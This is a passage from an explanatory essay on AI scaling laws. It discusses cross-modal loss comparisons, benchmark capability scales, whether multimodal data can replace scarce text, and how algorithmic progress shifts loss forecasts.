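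The floors differ too, so the same percentage change in total loss means something different for each modality. The group's example avoids this by subtracting the floors, then averages the three reducible losses with equal weights. The weights reflect a developer's priorities, and another developer could choose different ones and get a different mixture. They don't measure how much ability a given reduction in image loss adds compared with the same reduction in text loss.

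Comparisons can fail even between text models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on text collections from different years and decided they could not compare the models by loss on a fixed data set. They used the average of ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, accepting more noise.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a single scale of ability without using loss at all. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

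score = σ(a(C − H))

where C is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the benchmark's slope and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A single capability score misses some differences between modalities, even though benchmark scores share a unit. On GeoBench, a multimodal test, Google's Gemini models did better than their overall capability predicted and several Claude models did worse. On a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted. A sum of losses in different units is therefore also unlikely to fully describe the models' results on text and image benchmarks.

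### Whether other modalities can replace scarce text

Some forecasters expect images, video and sound to keep AI progress going after fresh text runs short. The fitted exponents seem to support this view, since the curve for images with captions is steeper than the curve for text in the 2026 fit.

A steep image curve measures only how fast a model learns images. Under Khandelwal's law, adding vision data makes a model worse at plain text. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, the vision tokens cancel the effect of about 50 billion text tokens. Interference is weaker in models that take images as input but don't generate them. Even so, in Wu's paired experiment with such models, adding images did almost nothing to improve plain-text loss.

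The case for multimodal data is stronger for abilities that need pictures. In the same experiment, pictures did lower the loss on the accompanying text, and by more as compute rose. Multimodal data could therefore extend what models can do without replacing the missing text. No fit published so far supports the expectation that images will make up for a shortage of text in, say, legal reasoning.

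### When the curve itself moves

Training methods improve during the period a forecast covers. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Overestimating compute leads outsiders to credit scale for progress that came from better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

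*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from Hoffmann's law and separates improvements in how efficiently models use data from improvements in how efficiently they use parameters. In the notation used here, one way to write this is

L = E + A/(uN)^α + B/(vD)^β

where u and v start at 1 and grow as methods improve. With v = 2, each token is worth as much as two tokens were before. The exponent stays the same and the prefactor of the data term falls to B/v^β, so progress shifts the learning curve without changing its slope, as long as v is the same at every D.

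Estimates of how fast the curve moves differ widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarizes work by Ho and colleagues, who combined their capability scale with data on training compute. It reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Patel and Han isolated pretraining by training combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch also counts better data as algorithmic progress, so whether data is counted doesn't explain the gap.

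The table shows how far off a forecast would be if it ignored these gains for two years. It uses 0.17, the compute exponent for text in Khandelwal's fit.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Forecast of reducible loss too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 24% |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 84% |

The second row is probably too pessimistic about the loss. The sixfold figure describes capability on benchmarks, which includes gains from reinforcement learning that don't lower the pretraining loss. The first row may be too optimistic because the experiments were small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small runs but much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, sparse models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 operations and 4 times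 as efficient at 10^25.

An efficiency improvement that grows with compute changes the exponent as well as the prefactor. If efficiency rises smoothly between Davidson's two points, it grows as compute to the power 0.11, which raises a compute exponent of 0.17 to 0.19. The data exponent also rose when Shukor's group replaced dense models with sparse ones. Small experiments with an old recipe would not reveal these changes.

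OpenAI's losses show how suddenly a trend can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. Extending the first line would have given a drop of about 0.017 between February and November 2026, while the second line gives 0.117. These trends over time combine changes in data, compute and methods, so no data exponent could have predicted the break. The test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

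The case against using today's exponents to forecast AI progress is strong over several years but weaker for the next run with the same recipe, as the success of the Delphi forecast suggests. A serious error in the fit, such as getting β wrong by 0.1, changes the data term by 26 percent at ten times the data. Ignoring two years of progress has about the same effect, even at the slower estimate of 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster can reduce the error from ignoring progress by refitting the curve whenever developers change their methods, which requires new small runs with the new recipe, not just new points at the end of the old curve.
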